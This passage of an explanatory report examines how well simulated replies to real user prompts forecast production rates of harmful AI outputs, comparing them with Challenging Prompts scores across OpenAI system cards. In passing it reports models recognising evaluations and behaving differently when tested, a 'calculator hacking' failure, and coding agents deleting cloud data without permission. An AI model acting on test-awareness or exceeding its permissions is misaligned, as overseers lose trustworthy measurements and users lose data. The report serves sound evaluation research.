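The team suspects that the error arose mainly because it generated the simulated replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch it has since corrected. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2 in a repeat of the check with GPT-5.5. This is encouraging, but a median doesn't rule out another large error in a single category.

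Changes in use over time are harder to correct for. In many categories, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions between releases. An analyst who uses a production rate as an anchor should therefore check when it was measured, since a December rate may not hold in January even if the model is the same.

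### Corrections before and after the outcomes were known

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found a programming error that had made the fitted line for Challenging Prompts look worse than it should. They also found that they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7.

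The table gives the number of categories in which simulation did better at each stage, with the p-value for its average advantage.

| Forecasts | Against the fitted line | Against GPT-5.2's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) |
| Revised, outcomes unseen | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) |

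Both corrections weakened the case for the team's own method, so the team probably did not choose them to favor it. Even so, Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation, because the team had already seen the results when it made the corrections. The first row matters most to someone deciding whether to release a model, since only those forecasts existed at the time. Their advantage over the fitted line could have been due to chance.

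The revision also didn't improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at release, estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000. The revised simulation lowered the forecast to 36.5 per 100,000, further from the observed rate of 63.4.

### Public conversations as a substitute

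Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations, could stand in for it. WildChat's creators collected the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the transcripts. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

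The rates estimated from WildChat differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent production data. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to tell a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 turns from one that occurs once in 20,000, but not to reliably detect a 50% rise.

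These prompts are years old and come from people who agreed to have their conversations published, but they produced far better estimates than the raw scores on Challenging Prompts, which came from OpenAI's own traffic. The way the prompts were selected seems to have mattered more than their age.

Outsiders also can't read the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read along with its reply for the categories concerned with honesty. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could have been due to chance. They caution that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than those of other companies, because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

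Another advantage of real prompts is that a model is less likely to identify them as a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of its own transcripts came from ordinary use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, but at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with users. If so, a red-team log of invented scenarios could understate the risk of some failures while exaggerating how often they occur.

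### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Forecasts become unreliable at rates well above that. The study predicted a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 turns for extremism, which is only two or three harmful replies in a sample of about 200,000. One more or one fewer would have changed the forecast by more than a third.

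Finding a new kind of failure is harder than measuring a known one. To check whether GPT-5.4 had introduced any new kinds, the team ran an automated audit on about 700,000 of its production conversations. They assumed that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. If so, it could reliably rule out new behaviours that occur more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 turns. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average. One that occurs once per 100,000 turns would appear only seven times on average, and would have about an 83% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

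The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4, and there is little evidence that it can find new failures. When the team ran it on simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, it identified calculator hacking, but that was the only new failure in the period and was fairly common. Even with a two-stage sample for much rarer failures, Williams and colleagues want developers to keep testing directly for severe ones, because a new capability may create risks that no old prompt would trigger.

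### What system cards report

OpenAI has published both kinds of figure for some of its models. In the GPT-5.5 card, it reported a failure rate of 17.8% on the challenging harassment prompts, about 320 times its estimate of 0.056% for ordinary turns. OpenAI warns that failure rates on Challenging Prompts don't represent average traffic, but a reader who saw only the 17.8% couldn't tell how large the difference was.

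Nobody has been able to check the 0.056% estimate against real use. By the time OpenAI prepared the GPT-5.6 card, it had changed its simulation too much to make a fair comparison. In the new card, OpenAI forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, compared with 56 for GPT-5.5 in the previous card. Most of this sixfold drop must come from the new method of measurement, because when OpenAI ran both models through the new simulation, it found significant changes only in sexual content and mental health.

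In the same comparison, the two kinds of evaluation gave opposite results for sexual content. On Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol failed slightly less often than GPT-5.5, at 5.2% instead of 5.6%. But the simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content in ordinary use would rise by 40%, from about 0.05% of turns to 0.07%.

Scores on Challenging Prompts can also change when the model hasn't. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.1 failed on 16.3% of the prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, but its failure rate in the GPT-5.5 card is 1.0%. GPT-5.5 failed on 13.2% of the hate prompts in its own card, which OpenAI traced to translation requests that didn't break its rules. In the GPT-5.6 card, after OpenAI had merged the hate and harassment tests, GPT-5.5's failure rate was zero. Anyone fitting a line from these scores to production rates would have to take all the scores from a single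 card, and the next card might still use a different test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies simulation to a different population, the company's own staff using its coding tool, Codex. Over 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's final turns (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Given sampling error alone, Astra's rate could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.09%. OpenAI presents the result as evidence about use inside the company, since outside customers may set different tasks. The card again gives results on Challenging Prompts for harmful content, but it has no section forecasting how often such content would appear in ChatGPT.

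Astra also appeared to recognise the simulation more often than earlier models had. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the comparison between the two models, but it gives weaker support to the 0.063% forecast, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

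Two later OpenAI publications from October 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, also include Challenging Prompts in their model safety sections, but with no matching evaluation on representative prompts. A reader who wants a base rate of harmful content for these models would have to use one from an earlier model. The GPT-5.4 results suggest that the earlier model's production rate would be a better guide than the new model's score on Challenging Prompts.
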